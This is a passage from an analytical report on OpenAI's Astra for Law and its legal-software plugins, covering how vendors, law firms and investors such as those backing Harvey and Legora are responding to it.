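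A shared standard saves a lot of work. If 26 vendors each wrote a separate connection to each of three labs, they would need 78 connections. With MCP, each vendor writes one server and each lab writes one client that connects to all of them, for a total of 29 pieces of software. Vendors still have to adapt to each lab's rules and security checks, but connecting to a second lab takes much less work than connecting to the first.

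Ironclad, which opened its link to ChatGPT before Astra for Law launched, describes how the link works. A user might ask which service agreements from the last six months capped liability. Ironclad's server uses the company's own AI, Ironclad Assistant, to turn the question into a search, then returns the matching contract data to ChatGPT. The user sees only ChatGPT, although Ironclad Assistant has done much of the work.

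### The plugins announced in September

OpenAI announced 26 partner plugins on 17 September but named very few of the partners. The legal technology journalist Bob Ambrogi asked for the full list and got no answer, so he compiled one from the emails vendors sent him. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, lists 12 plugins. With iManage, which OpenAI did name, that makes 13:

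| Function | Plugin | What it lets ChatGPT do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | iManage | Search, read, file and save the firm's documents |
| | NetDocuments | Find and use documents stored in NetDocuments |
| | DeepJudge | Search internal documents and retrieve their content |
| Evidence | Everlaw | Search and analyse the evidence in a case |
| | Relativity | Set up workspaces, organise case data and manage legal operations |
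| Contracts | Ironclad | Search contracts and the workflows for approving them |
| Research | CourtListener | Search the Free Law Project's legal research materials |
| | Descrybe | Search structured US primary law |
| | Clio's Vincent | Use Clio's legal content and matter information, in Codex |
| Firm data | Intapp Celeste | Search, create and update records in Intapp's software |
| | Litera | Answer questions about the firm's experience, relationships and people |
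| | Laurel | Retrieve time entries and activities |
| Help for the public | LegalZoom | Answer questions and find LegalZoom's resources |

Some of these plugins may not be among OpenAI's 26, since Ambrogi listed the ones he had heard of. UniCourt announced another research plugin the day after the launch. Thomson Reuters was bringing information from HighQ, its software for managing legal matters, into ChatGPT alongside the preview of its CoCounsel connector (Riley).

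It is unclear whether Harvey and Legora have plugins. Ambrogi counts them among the plugin vendors that OpenAI named, but OpenAI describes them in its announcement as API customers. A Harvey plugin would let lawyers use Harvey inside ChatGPT without opening Harvey's own app, so Harvey would have the same problem as the other vendors in the table.

The plugins could reach many more lawyers in September than Astra for Law could. Only selected firms had Astra for Law, but any firm with both ChatGPT Enterprise and Everlaw could connect the two on launch day. Ironclad's link to ChatGPT was available before Astra for Law, so the plugins would have had some of their effect on vendors even if OpenAI had never built a legal product.

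### Everlaw, Relativity and Ironclad

Everlaw and Relativity compete to store and sort the evidence in lawsuits, and they have given ChatGPT very different amounts of access to it.

To use Everlaw's plugin, a lawyer needs ChatGPT Enterprise and an Everlaw account with access to the case. ChatGPT can then list the projects, binders and datasets the lawyer may open, and find documents about a person, company, issue or event. It can also draft an initial overview of the main people and the timeline, with links to the supporting documents. *Everlaw Brings Frontier AI Closer to the Evidence with ChatGPT Plugin* (Sullivan, 2026) adds that ChatGPT can report on a project's progress and billing. Everlaw's list of the plugin's functions doesn't include marking documents as relevant or privileged, which takes up much of reviewers' time. Sullivan, who writes for Everlaw, expects more sophisticated searches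 as the integration expands.

Sullivan also says that lawyers can work on documents without exporting or copying them. This is an advantage over downloading thousands of emails and uploading them to ChatGPT, because the collection stays in Everlaw with its permissions intact, although the passages ChatGPT reads do leave Everlaw.

Relativity's plugin requires ChatGPT Enterprise and Relativity aiR, the company's main product, which was called RelativityOne until the day before the launch (Relativity, 2026). With the plugin, ChatGPT can create a workspace for a new case, organise its data and handle some of the administration. Relativity's description doesn't mention answering questions from the evidence. The company's connector for Anthropic's Claude is similar. It sets up matters, controls access to them and analyses usage, according to Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale*.

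Five weeks before the plugin came out, Relativity launched its own assistant, claiR, which answers plain-language questions about the whole record of a matter and cites its sources (Relativity, 2026). Robbie (2026), in *Relativity launches AI tool letting lawyers talk directly to their data*, describes it as a faster way for lawyers to work with their legal data. Relativity seems to have limited the ChatGPT plugin to administration so that claiR handles the evidence. It hasn't given this reason, and it may just have started with the functions that were simplest to connect.

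Everlaw has taken a greater risk than Relativity. Its press release contrasts the plugin with tools limited to "administrative or surface-level functions" (Everlaw (2026)), very probably meaning Relativity's. But Everlaw also sells AI tools, including a writing assistant and a review assistant, and a lawyer who can question the evidence from ChatGPT has less reason to pay for them. Relativity may lose cases to Everlaw if lawyers come to expect ChatGPT to read their evidence, but it will look wise to have held back if they stop buying the evidence companies' own AI.

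Ironclad divides the work between ChatGPT and its own product differently. Customers can ask ChatGPT whether they have a confidentiality agreement with a particular company, when a contract renews or who still has to approve a deal. The answers cover only contracts the user already has permission to see. Ironclad directs customers to its own product to review risk, mark up a contract against a playbook or manage a negotiation. It calls itself the system of record and ChatGPT the "natural language interface".

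OpenAI doesn't have to keep to this line. Marking up a contract against a playbook is very close to what its engineers built for Sullivan & Cromwell, and a lawyer can upload a contract to ChatGPT and ask for changes without using Ironclad. Ironclad's co-founder, Boehmig, also runs OpenAI's legal business, and he knows well which parts of contract software customers pay for. In June, Legal IT Insider listed contract management among the areas his appointment could affect.

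### Why vendors join anyway

The vendors' stated reasons are mostly about what customers want. iManage's chief executive, Neil Araujo, said customers want to choose their AI tools "without compromising the governance around their most important knowledge". Ironclad said people don't want to open five tabs to find out whether someone has signed an agreement. Everlaw's chief executive, AJ Shankar, said AI is only as good as the evidence behind it. These reasons are plausible, but they come from marketing material. The iManage and Everlaw press releases contain the same statement by Boehmig about what makes each firm distinctive, with only the vendor's name changed.

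None of them mentions the risks of refusing to offer a plugin. Lawyers who like ChatGPT will use it whether or not iManage approves, and without a plugin some will download documents and upload them by hand. iManage would then lose track of the copies. Its customers could also move to NetDocuments, which has a plugin.

A vendor can afford to lose some sales of its own assistant if the plugin keeps customers from leaving. Suppose a hypothetical document company charges $60 a month per user and sells an AI assistant for another $20, which half its users buy, so it earns an average of $70 per user. If a ChatGPT plugin led half of the assistant's buyers to cancel, the average would fall to $65. If the company refused to build the plugin and lost a tenth of its customers, it would earn $63 per original user. The company would therefore earn more by building the plugin if refusing would drive away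 more than about 7% of its customers.

A startup that sells only the $20 assistant doesn't collect the $60, so it would lose half its revenue if half its buyers cancelled. The plugins are therefore much safer for a company that stores a firm's files than for one that only sells answers about them.

The plugins also benefit the two kinds of company differently. iManage's and Everlaw's plugins are useful only to people who already have an account, so they help more with keeping customers than with finding new ones. Everlaw is already well known, with 93 of the 200 highest-grossing American law firms as customers. Small research companies like Descrybe have more to gain from appearing in ChatGPT, because most lawyers have never heard of them.

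It is still only a prediction that lawyers will work in ChatGPT instead of the vendors' own products. iManage and Everlaw announced their plugins within days of the launch, too early to report how many lawyers use them. The most useful figure would be how many of a vendor's customers stop paying for its assistant after they connect ChatGPT, but vendors have little reason to publish it. The closest thing to evidence on use is Anthropic's claim that lawyers had become more engaged users of Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, than any other group of knowledge workers. ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers* quotes the claim without a number. If the claim is true, at least some lawyers will happily work in an AI lab's product when the right tools are connected to it.

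### Joining several labs, or none

Most of the better-known partners also connect to assistants from other companies. iManage, NetDocuments, Everlaw, Relativity and Thomson Reuters connect to Claude, as does Harvey (ABA Journal). Ironclad connects to Claude and to Slackbot, Slack's assistant.

Connecting to several labs makes a vendor less dependent on any one of them. If OpenAI began charging iManage for its place in ChatGPT, or favoured a document store of its own, iManage could point customers to Claude. OpenAI also can't win many law firms just by having iManage's plugin, because Anthropic has one too. But a lawyer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude is still working in a lab's interface instead of iManage's.

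LexisNexis may have stayed out of ChatGPT. It is missing from Ambrogi's list and from the companies OpenAI named, though the list is too incomplete to prove anything. LexisNexis clearly wants lawyers to work in its own assistant, Protégé. According to LexisNexis' *Legal AI Integrations for Microsoft 365, DMS, and Legal Workflows*, Protégé can connect to iManage, NetDocuments and SharePoint, so it can draw on a firm's own documents alongside LexisNexis' legal sources. iManage therefore supplies files to ChatGPT, Claude and Protégé, and doesn't have to guess which of them lawyers will prefer.

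Thomson Reuters lets ChatGPT connect to its products while selling CoCounsel to the same lawyers. Its technology chief, Hron, said at the launch that "the value is not in connectivity alone". He is right that a connection adds little unless the product behind it is valuable. Thomson Reuters has Westlaw, but many smaller vendors have nothing comparable.

### Which vendors are hard to replace

A simple way to judge a vendor's position is to ask what ChatGPT could no longer do if the firm cancelled the vendor's subscription.

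Without iManage or NetDocuments, ChatGPT would lose access to a law firm's files, their past versions and the rules on who may open them. A firm can move all this to another system, but doing so is slow, and a mistake in the permissions could expose one client's documents to another client's lawyers. Ironclad is similarly hard for companies to replace, because it stores their contracts and runs the approvals. Intapp, Litera and Laurel hold smaller sets of records that a firm would still miss.

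Plugins may slowly weaken even this protection. Firms stay with iManage partly because their lawyers know how to use it. If those lawyers reach their files only through ChatGPT, they will hardly notice when the firm switches to a cheaper document system. The records would still be hard to move, but fewer people would object to the switch.

A law firm that uses Everlaw or Relativity won't want to move five million emails elsewhere halfway through a lawsuit, but it can choose a different vendor for its next case. Both companies therefore have a strong reason to care which of them works better with ChatGPT.

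DeepJudge is more exposed. It searches documents that firms usually keep in someone else's system, and iManage's plugin now lets ChatGPT search those documents directly. DeepJudge may well search them better, particularly when a firm's knowledge is spread across several systems. But it has to keep proving that, while firms would find iManage hard to remove even if its search were mediocre.

The research plugins also face different risks. If a firm cancelled Descrybe, it would lose Descrybe's analysis, but ChatGPT could still get American cases from CourtListener. Vincent is harder to replace because it can draw on Clio's foreign law and matter files. The Free Law Project, the charity behind CourtListener, has no assistant of its own to protect, so wider use is a success for it.

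Most of the companies in strong positions here are established suppliers, and most of the young ones sell search or analysis. This is bad news for startups, including those that never built a plugin. Before the launch, the legal software company Vaquill AI argued that the hard part of legal work had rarely been the model itself, but getting the right documents to it. It said the labs were selling a layer that connected to systems firms already paid for, and that none of them was selling a legal database. The point about documents holds up well, but OpenAI's search index has since made the claim about databases doubtful.

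Harvey and Legora solved that problem for law firms before OpenAI did, and charged for it. Harvey announced its library of connectors only in June, three months before OpenAI's partners gave ChatGPT many of the same kinds of access. The owners of the records built most of the plugins, so OpenAI did not have to write all 26 itself. A firm with iManage and ChatGPT Enterprise can now ask ChatGPT about its own files without buying Harvey or Legora.

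The plugins don't replace everything the two companies do with those files. In the review of 200 supply contracts, iManage's plugin could find the contracts and ChatGPT could read them, but someone would still have to build the workflow and the grid that Legora already sells as Tabular Review. A lawyer with one agreement and two amendments needs Tabular Review much less.

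## How law firms choose between OpenAI and a specialist vendor

A law firm has to decide whether it may send its files to a product like ChatGPT, and that decision can rule the product out before anyone compares the quality of its drafting. In *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey*, Asplund interviewed an unnamed innovation director on behalf of the research company Sacra. The director rejects any vendor that trains on the firm's data, can't give the firm a private environment, or lets data leave the firm's control. The firm may use tools like Claude to teach its lawyers about AI, but not for legal work.

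### What a firm has to settle first

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 confirmed that lawyers may use generative AI if they meet their duties of competence, supervision and confidentiality, according to GC AI, which sells AI software to companies' legal departments. Those duties are broad, so a firm has to turn them into software settings and contract terms with its supplier.

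Whether a vendor trains its models on a firm's data is the easiest point to settle. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and specialist vendors make similar promises. But Walther, who writes about AI for Texas lawyers, warns that switching off training doesn't deal with memory, stored chats and files, or the separation of matters. If ChatGPT's memory feature carries a detail from a lawyer's work for one client into a memo for another, the lawyer has breached a confidence even if no model was trained on that detail.

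Data retention is a harder issue. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, reviewed several major model providers and found that they typically keep data for 30 days, though they may agree to keep none. A court can override a promise to delete data later. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer ChatGPT and API logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Spellbook, which sells contract-drafting software. A supplier that never stored a conversation has no log to preserve. The ARDC also advises that business tools without zero retention may be unsuitable for sensitive personal information, especially if the client hasn't given informed consent.

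Attorney-client privilege is the least settled issue. It lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, and the client can lose it by sharing them with an outsider. In the Heppner case, Judge Jed Rakoff held that an AI tool is not an attorney and owes no duty of confidentiality. He left open whether enterprise tools might be treated differently when used at a lawyer's direction (Spellbook). A law firm using ChatGPT Enterprise or Harvey is much closer to that situation than to a client typing into a personal account. GC AI claims that its privacy terms meet the judge's test, but this is a sales claim that a court has yet to confirm.

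Finally, the firm's ethical walls have to cover whatever the AI system stores, including past conversations and drafts, as well as the original documents.

### How the controls compare

Thomson Reuters publishes a list of controls for CoCounsel, which helps fill in the comparison where less is public about Harvey and Legora:

| Control | OpenAI | Specialist vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Training on client material | None by default for business customers | Legora and CoCounsel promise none |
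| Retention by the lab | None on the API for eligible firms | Depends on the vendor's agreement with each lab; CoCounsel and GC AI advertise zero retention |
| Human review | None by default in ChatGPT Enterprise | Depends partly on the lab that supplies the model |
| Walls between clients | Design in progress with Latham & Watkins at launch | Harvey separates clients' matters; CoCounsel limits access by role |
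| Records of use | An interface for logging and audits | CoCounsel tracks every interaction |

A law firm can now get much the same terms on training and retention from OpenAI as from a specialist. Specialists can't easily offer better terms, because they also send the text to a lab. OpenAI has also had time to build up its controls, having introduced the logging interface in 2024 for industries including legal services (OpenAI). Legora used OpenAI's API directly for its first few weeks, then moved to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud because its clients needed something "more robust" (Microsoft). A firm has less reason to go through Microsoft today.

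The specialists' clearest lead is in keeping clients apart, which OpenAI was still working out in September.

In September, firms apparently could not get Astra for Law under OpenAI's zero-retention terms. Those terms applied to the API, but selected firms got Astra for Law inside ChatGPT, and the legal version for the API had no release date. Firms that wanted zero retention from OpenAI could use the general model through the API.

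Buying from a specialist changes who negotiates data retention with the AI lab. According to the Illinois ARDC, lawyers who use a lab's own product must negotiate and manage the retention period themselves, but if they use a vendor's product that reaches the model through an API, the vendor controls that setting. A firm that buys Harvey therefore doesn't have to negotiate zero retention with OpenAI, which helps a firm with little bargaining power. It still has to check that Harvey has secured zero retention from every lab whose models Harvey uses, and how Harvey itself stores data.

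Those labs' terms differ. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days where safety monitoring requires it. Human reviewers can read only content that its automated system flags, and customers can check a log of each time a reviewer reads their content. A firm that insists on zero retention everywhere may have to do without some of the best models, whether it buys directly or through Harvey.

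### The five firms that worked with OpenAI

At the launch, Reuters named five firms that had helped OpenAI test and develop its legal tools: Wachtell Lipton, Latham & Watkins, Cooley, Ropes & Gray and Sullivan & Cromwell. It did not report that any of them had bought Astra for Law.

Sullivan & Cromwell and Ropes & Gray went furthest with OpenAI, whose engineers built tools on ChatGPT Enterprise for the firms' deal work. Both firms presumably have a subscription, but the terms are private, and OpenAI had good reason to offer favorable ones to firms it would name in its announcement. Cooley also has its own tool. Latham's known role is to advise on governance, which it can do without committing to buy the result. Less is known about what Wachtell Lipton did.

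The engineers' work resembles a service that OpenAI was already selling to large organisations. Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Launches 'Deployment Company'* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a typical project, which begins by finding where AI would help most. The customer's leaders then choose a few workflows, and OpenAI's engineers build and test the systems inside the organisation. According to the article, about two dozen much smaller legal technology consultancies already do this. OpenAI is competing with them, as well as with Harvey, at the top of the market.

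At least one of the five, Latham, seems to use Harvey too. Sacra's *Client demand drives Harvey adoption* lists the firm among Harvey's partnerships but gives no details of the contract. It is unclear whether the other four pay for Harvey, Legora or a similar product.

Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian corporate law firm outside this group, uses both kinds of supplier. According to a customer story from OpenAI (2026), the firm introduced ChatGPT Enterprise to its operations teams first. Staff use it for recruitment, spreadsheets and the 400 to 500 pitches the firm makes each year. In June, 87% of the seats the firm had switched on were active, more than twice its usual rate for new tools. Lawyers who use ChatGPT use it for the operational side of their work, and the firm runs its legal workflows on approved platforms such as Harvey.

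That division of labour suited both suppliers. But OpenAI published the story on 1 September, 16 days before it launched a product for the legal work that Gilbert + Tobin gives to Harvey. The firm already has a ChatGPT subscription, training and access to a data centre in the right country, so it could move that work to ChatGPT if it comes to trust it.

### Buying a product or building one

A firm can buy a specialist's product, buy a lab's product, or build its own tools on a lab's model. Large firms often do more than one of these. Dentons, for example, uses both Legora and ChatGPT Enterprise. Dentons' deal with OpenAI gave its offices in the UK, Ireland and the Middle East early access to new models and technical help building tools, according to Shortall in *Dentons enters partnership with OpenAI*.

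Willkie Farr has built more of its own software than most law firms. Legal IT Insider's *Willkie Farr partners with OpenAI to develop proprietary AI platforms and solutions* lists five platforms the firm developed, including one for private funds and one for claimants in class actions. OpenAI's models will help power the next versions, and the firm is also giving all its staff ChatGPT Enterprise.

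Price is a strong reason for firms to build their own tools. Asplund's interviewee said that giving Harvey or Legora to the whole firm would cost more than it was worth, so practice groups got 5 to 20 seats each. At the unverified price of $1,000 per user per month, 20 seats cost $240,000 a year and 1,000 seats cost $12 million. The firm's own AI tool is available to everyone at a lower cost.

A firm that builds its own tool has to pay for the tokens it uses. Michael Kennedy, a technology head at the British firm Addleshaw Goddard, told the Law Society Gazette in June that token costs "keep going up", whereas a subscriber just pays the subscription. OpenAI has since cut its price per token, but the bill can still rise if lawyers use the tool more or agents work longer on each task. With a subscription at a fixed price per seat, the vendor takes that risk. Legal IT Insider warned that the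 labs' move to charging by use might make building too expensive.

Specialist vendors have an advantage in training and support. Asplund's interviewee considers training a high priority and expects any lawyer or paralegal to be able to book a one-to-one session. A vendor with a few hundred law firms as customers can hire enough staff to offer this. OpenAI has sent engineers to some of the richest firms, but others may have to do more of the work themselves, as Gilbert + Tobin did when its staff went from team to team demonstrating ChatGPT.

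Many home-made tools fail at integration. Will Chen, a former Latham lawyer, built an open-source platform called MikeOSS in two weeks, and it does much of what Harvey and Legora do (Goodman). Kennedy said that people like him can easily build a copy of Legora to show colleagues. The hard part is security, access control and connections to the firm's knowledge and billing systems, and few firms have enough developers for that. He called the labs' legal products "surface-level" because a firm has to adapt them to its own work and to its rules on where data is stored. Astra for Law and its plugins have since made some of the connections to firm systems easier.

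A specialist makes it easier to change models, since Harvey and Legora both use models from several labs, while ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's. A firm's own tool can use any model if the developers plan for it, but they then have to test each new model. David Wakeling leads the AI advisory practice at A&O Shearman, an early Harvey customer. At a Harvey event, he called choosing a vendor "a bet" and said firms needed to be agile because Google or Anthropic might produce a competitor (Law360).

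A law firm answers to the court for mistakes whichever product it chooses. Goodman reports that a junior associate at Pinsent Masons gave a London court inaccurate material from an AI tool the firm was piloting. When the judge asked about a citation, the associate replied with an AI-written explanation that was also inaccurate. The chat transcript showed that the tool's output included repeated reminders to check citations. The judge criticised the firm for failing to supervise the associate, and the firm apologised and referred itself to its regulator.

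The choice of supplier affects what a law firm can do after an error. A firm that bought a finished product has one company to complain to, even if the model was at fault, but a firm that built its own tool has to work out whether the model, the search or its own instructions caused the error, and may have nobody to claim against. How much either firm could recover depends on private contracts.

Building makes most sense for work that sets a firm apart. Kirkland & Ellis, which has announced a $500 million AI strategy, is working with the software company Palantir on a platform for forming private equity funds. Alex Smith of iManage told Goodman that firms build such tools to protect expertise they don't want to give to generic AI, and that they probably buy the generic products too. Legora's Alex Fortescue-Webb thinks building a full platform doesn't make economic sense for most firms. He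 has an interest in saying so, but Kennedy, who builds AI tools himself, largely agrees.

Narrow tools also threaten Harvey and Legora. Asplund's interviewee said that drafting tools built by teams that included former lawyers from the relevant practice area did better than general platforms because the tools asked the right follow-up questions. A firm that moves work from Harvey may therefore give some of it to a smaller specialist instead of OpenAI.

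### Small firms

Small firms can do little with Astra for Law so far, because it requires ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's approval. The leading specialists don't suit them very well either. A small firm buys fewer seats, so each sale can cost the vendor more, according to Artificial Lawyer's *CRS -> Harvey; Dentons -> Legora; DLA -> Newcode* (2025). A comparison on a Duke University (2026) site recommends Harvey for large teams that need strict governance and isolated data, and Claude with open-source connectors for professionals who want to avoid seat minimums and rigid contracts.

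Small firms risk picking the wrong ChatGPT plan. GC AI lists ChatGPT Pro as a consumer plan, which allows training on users' data by default and has no zero-retention option, though a solo lawyer might reasonably assume that $100 or $200 a month buys business privacy. ChatGPT Business, which is meant for smaller organisations, excludes training by default.

AI use was already common among legal professionals before Astra for Law. Clio's *OpenAI's Usage Policies Update and the Case for Legal-Specific AI* cites a 2025 survey in which 79% of legal professionals, and 93% of those in mid-sized firms, used AI. Spellbook reports that a 2026 survey by the software company 8am found adoption of legal-specific tools had risen from 21% to 42% in a year. Clio and Spellbook sell such tools and don't give sample sizes for these figures. If 8am's figures are roughly right, more than half of the market had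 not yet bought a legal product when OpenAI launched Astra for Law. OpenAI could win many of those customers without taking any from Harvey, but startups that hoped to sign them would still lose out.

### Company legal departments

A company's legal department acts for one client, its employer, so it has less need for the information barriers that law firms require. It still has to protect privilege and keep most colleagues from seeing some matters, such as an investigation of a senior manager. But it doesn't need many of the features that give Harvey an advantage over OpenAI.

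A company's legal department may already have ChatGPT Enterprise because the company bought it for everyone. Since November, these departments have been able to ask OpenAI for Astra for Law without finding a new supplier. GC AI, a specialist vendor, advertises a price of $500 a month and offers each customer a logically isolated database. That may be good value for a department with sensitive work, but the general counsel would have to justify the extra bill to the finance director by explaining why ChatGPT isn't enough.

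Spellbook cites a 2026 report by FTI Consulting and Relativity in which 87% of general counsel said their teams used generative AI, but again gives no sample size.

Legal departments also influence what their law firms buy. Asplund's interviewee said that some clients refuse to allow AI on their matters, while others tell the firm to use the same tools they do. Clients had asked for Harvey by name, partly because they had seen it in the news and in sponsorship deals. This has helped Harvey so far, so its celebrity advertising seems more worthwhile. If companies start using Astra for Law, the same pressure could help OpenAI.

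### What firms have signed since September

No law firm is known to have dropped a specialist vendor or renegotiated its contract because of Astra for Law. Most known decisions by large firms have favored specialist vendors.

In October, Hogan Lovells Cadwalader signed contracts with both Harvey and Legora. *Ingen global advokatbyrå klarar sig med en AI-lösning* (Eriksson, 2026) reports that the firm wanted the best technology without depending on one supplier. Its chief executive, Miguel Zaldivar, said no single AI product could meet all of a global firm's needs. A year earlier, Artificial Lawyer had thought a firm with Harvey might not also buy Legora. Firms willing to pay for two similar products may well add OpenAI's as a third before cancelling either.

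Addleshaw Goddard has shown that it will replace an AI vendor when it finds a better one, but two months after OpenAI's launch it chose another specialist. In March 2025 Addleshaw Goddard (2025) announced that, after almost a year of talks, it was adopting Legora to replace an earlier AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. It was still using Legora in June 2026, alongside its own tool, AGPT. In November it agreed to give Harvey to more than 3,400 lawyers and other staff, according to Law360's *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption*. It is unclear whether the firm will keep Legora.

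Wotton Kearney, an Asia-Pacific insurance law firm, extended Harvey to the whole firm in November after a pilot, according to LawFuel's sponsored post *Wotton Kearney Adopts Harvey Firmwide Across Asia Pacific* (2026). Fieldfisher is giving Legora to around 1,400 lawyers and staff, according to Irish Legal News' *Fieldfisher deploys Legora across its international network*. These deals suggest that the 5-to-20-seat pattern at the firm of Asplund's interviewee is far from universal.

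A&O Shearman is investing heavily in its own AI work. *A&O Shearman announces new AI strategy, valued at $1.1bn over five years* (Peacock, 2026) reports that the firm will commit 3% of each practice's time to a programme led by its lawyers, which is 54 hours a year for a lawyer who works 1,800. The word "valued" suggests that the $1.1 billion includes the value of this time as well as cash. The programme could reduce the firm's need for Harvey, but it could also lead its lawyers to find more uses for Harvey.

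These announcements are weak evidence that OpenAI's launch has had no effect, because firms probably made most of the decisions before they could try the product. Asplund's interviewee said it usually takes about six months to get from a successful demo to the start of a pilot. The security review takes longest, and redlining the contracts can add several weeks. *Harvey rolls out across Macpherson Kelley* (Neilson, 2026) describes an Australian firm that evaluated Harvey for 12 months before giving it to all eight of its practice groups. If a firm asked for Astra for Law on 17 November, when OpenAI opened requests to every Enterprise customer, it would start a pilot in May 2027 on the six-month timetable, or make its decision in November 2027 if it took as long as Macpherson Kelley.

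Existing contracts also delay switching. Asplund's interviewee rarely signs for more than a year at first and prefers six months. If one-year contracts expire evenly through the year, about 22% of them came up for renewal in the 79 days from the launch to 5 December. For the first 61 of those days, only selected firms could have moved to Astra for Law. Firms with longer contracts may have to wait years, or pay for two products during the switch.

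Outsiders may also miss the first signs of switching. Vendors announce new customers, but neither they nor their customers have much reason to announce cancellations. Asplund's interviewee reassigns licences whenever a lawyer stops using a tool, so the firm would notice quickly if its lawyers began to prefer ChatGPT. It could then renew Harvey for ten lawyers instead of 20 without outsiders knowing.

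## Investors' response

Law firms may take a year to decide whether to move work to OpenAI, but investors have to estimate now how many will, because the price of a stake in a legal AI company depends on how many subscriptions they expect it to sell in the years ahead. Harvey's latest investors estimated its future sales just before Astra for Law came out.

### Harvey's round of 9 September

Eight days before the launch, Harvey (2026) announced that it had raised $550 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion. Weinberg wrote on LinkedIn that Harvey had more than 3,000 customers and had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions (Ambrogi, 2026). In March it had 1,300 customers and a valuation of $11 billion (Stanciuc, 2026).

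The $15.5 billion valuation includes the new money, so the investors bought about 3.5% of Harvey. It values every share at the price they paid, though other shareholders' shares may be worth less. Late-stage investors often negotiate the right to get their money back before other shareholders in a sale, which makes overpaying less risky for them. Harvey hasn't published the terms of this investment.

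Two venture firms, Diffusion and Lightspeed, led the round. Harvey lists both as new investors, but Diffusion's co-founder, Kris Fredrickson, had backed Harvey for years through the investment firm Coatue (Stanciuc). Fortune (2025) also lists him as a participant in Harvey's June 2025 round, at a $5 billion valuation. Lightspeed's investment is therefore better evidence of how an outsider valued Harvey. Whale Rock, a hedge fund that rarely makes venture investments, also invested for the first time, according to Institutional Investor's *Whale Rock Makes Rare VC Bet on Harvey at $15.5B*.

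Everyone in Harvey's funding round could have known that OpenAI was working on legal products, since Boehmig had announced in June that he was leading them. They probably settled the price well before September. PYMNTS's *Harvey Targets $15.5 Billion Valuation as Revenue Surges Past $350 Million* (2026) relayed a report on 7 August that Harvey was in talks at a $15.5 billion valuation. The price stayed the same over the next month, during which Google launched its legal product and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

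The public didn't yet know about the search index, the 26 plugins or OpenAI's work at Sullivan & Cromwell. Harvey may have known more, because OpenAI named it at the launch as a future customer for the legal configuration, and Harvey may have told its investors. The investors had reason to expect at least some competition from OpenAI, and they still paid 41% more than the March price.

Measured against revenue, though, Harvey had become cheaper since March:

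| Date | Valuation | Nearest known ARR | Valuation divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $8 billion | $190 million (January) | 42 |
| March 2026 | $11 billion | $200–235 million (estimate) | 47–55 |
| August 2026 (talks) | $15.5 billion | Above $350 million | 44 |
| September 2026 | $15.5 billion | Above $400 million | 39 |

The December valuation comes from Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026). The March ARR is an estimate. Stanciuc writes that revenue roughly doubled between the March and September rounds, which suggests about $200 million in March. Steady growth from January to August would give about $235 million.

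Investors may have paid less per dollar of revenue in September than in March because they were more worried about the AI labs. But the ratio of valuation to revenue usually falls as a company grows, since doubling $400 million of revenue is harder than doubling $190 million. Worry about the labs also doesn't fit the higher March ratio very well, because investors accepted it only weeks after Anthropic's legal tool had set off a worldwide fall in software shares.

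### Lightspeed's reasons

Lightspeed argues in *Helping Legal Teams Own Their Intelligence* (2026) that companies will gain their next advantage in AI from their own knowledge, standards and judgement, because everyone can get the same models. Harvey's role in this is to turn a law firm's past work into something the firm can keep using.

This is a good reason to expect law firms to want more than a bare model, but a weaker reason to expect them to buy it from Harvey. When OpenAI launched Astra for Law eight days later, it invited firms to build products and workflows "around their expertise", which is nearly the same offer as Harvey's. Because the knowledge belongs to the law firm, the firm can take it to either company.

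Lightspeed also points to heavier use by Harvey's customers, from 1 trillion tokens in January to 14.6 trillion in June. Lawyers evidently rely on the product more, but Harvey's revenue grew much more slowly than its token use. ARR of $190 million is about $16 million a month, so Harvey earned roughly $16 per million tokens in January. Even at August's ARR of $350 million, it would have earned only about $2 per million in June.

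At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, Harvey's June usage would have cost $146 million, five times its monthly revenue. Harvey certainly paid far less, because it sends bulk work to cheaper models and labs commonly discount text that a customer sends repeatedly. But a company earning $2 per million tokens can't send most of its work to the best model at list price.

This makes Lightspeed's argument that Harvey can save money with its own models more convincing. *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that running a model usually costs much more over time than training it, so a company with heavy use can recover the cost of training. Weinberg said the new money would go into "people and compute", including more training (Ambrogi).

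Lightspeed adds that general models still do badly on LAB, but an AI company such as OpenAI could improve those results as easily as a legal AI vendor could. Lightspeed finally argues that Harvey's tools for security, oversight and workflows could serve other professions. Harvey's valuation may therefore partly reflect investors' hope that it will sell to accountants and consultants, but OpenAI could pursue those customers too.

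### How much Harvey has to grow

At $15.5 billion, investors paid about 39 times ARR. Suppose that buyers later pay only 10 times, a more normal ratio for a large software company. Harvey would then need ARR of $1.55 billion just to be worth what it was in September. If its ARR grows at a yearly rate *g*, the time this takes is:

years = ln(1.55 ÷ 0.4) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

At 100% annual growth it takes about two years, and at 50% about 3.3 years. Legora's valuation is higher relative to its revenue. In *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world*, Asplund estimates that Legora reached $100 million in ARR in April 2026 and gives its valuation as $5.6 billion, which is 56 times its ARR.

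| | Harvey | Legora |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $15.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| ARR | Above $400 million (September) | About $100 million (April, estimate) |
| ARR needed at 10 times | $1.55 billion | $560 million |
| Years at 100% growth | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Years at 50% growth | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Harvey's target looks reachable at its recent pace. Its ARR more than doubled between January and September, an annual growth rate of about 200%. But few companies keep that up, and hitting the target would only return the $550 million that investors put in. If they want to triple their money in five years, Harvey needs ARR of $4.65 billion at the same valuation of 10 times ARR, which means growing 63% a year. Selling more shares before then would raise the target further.

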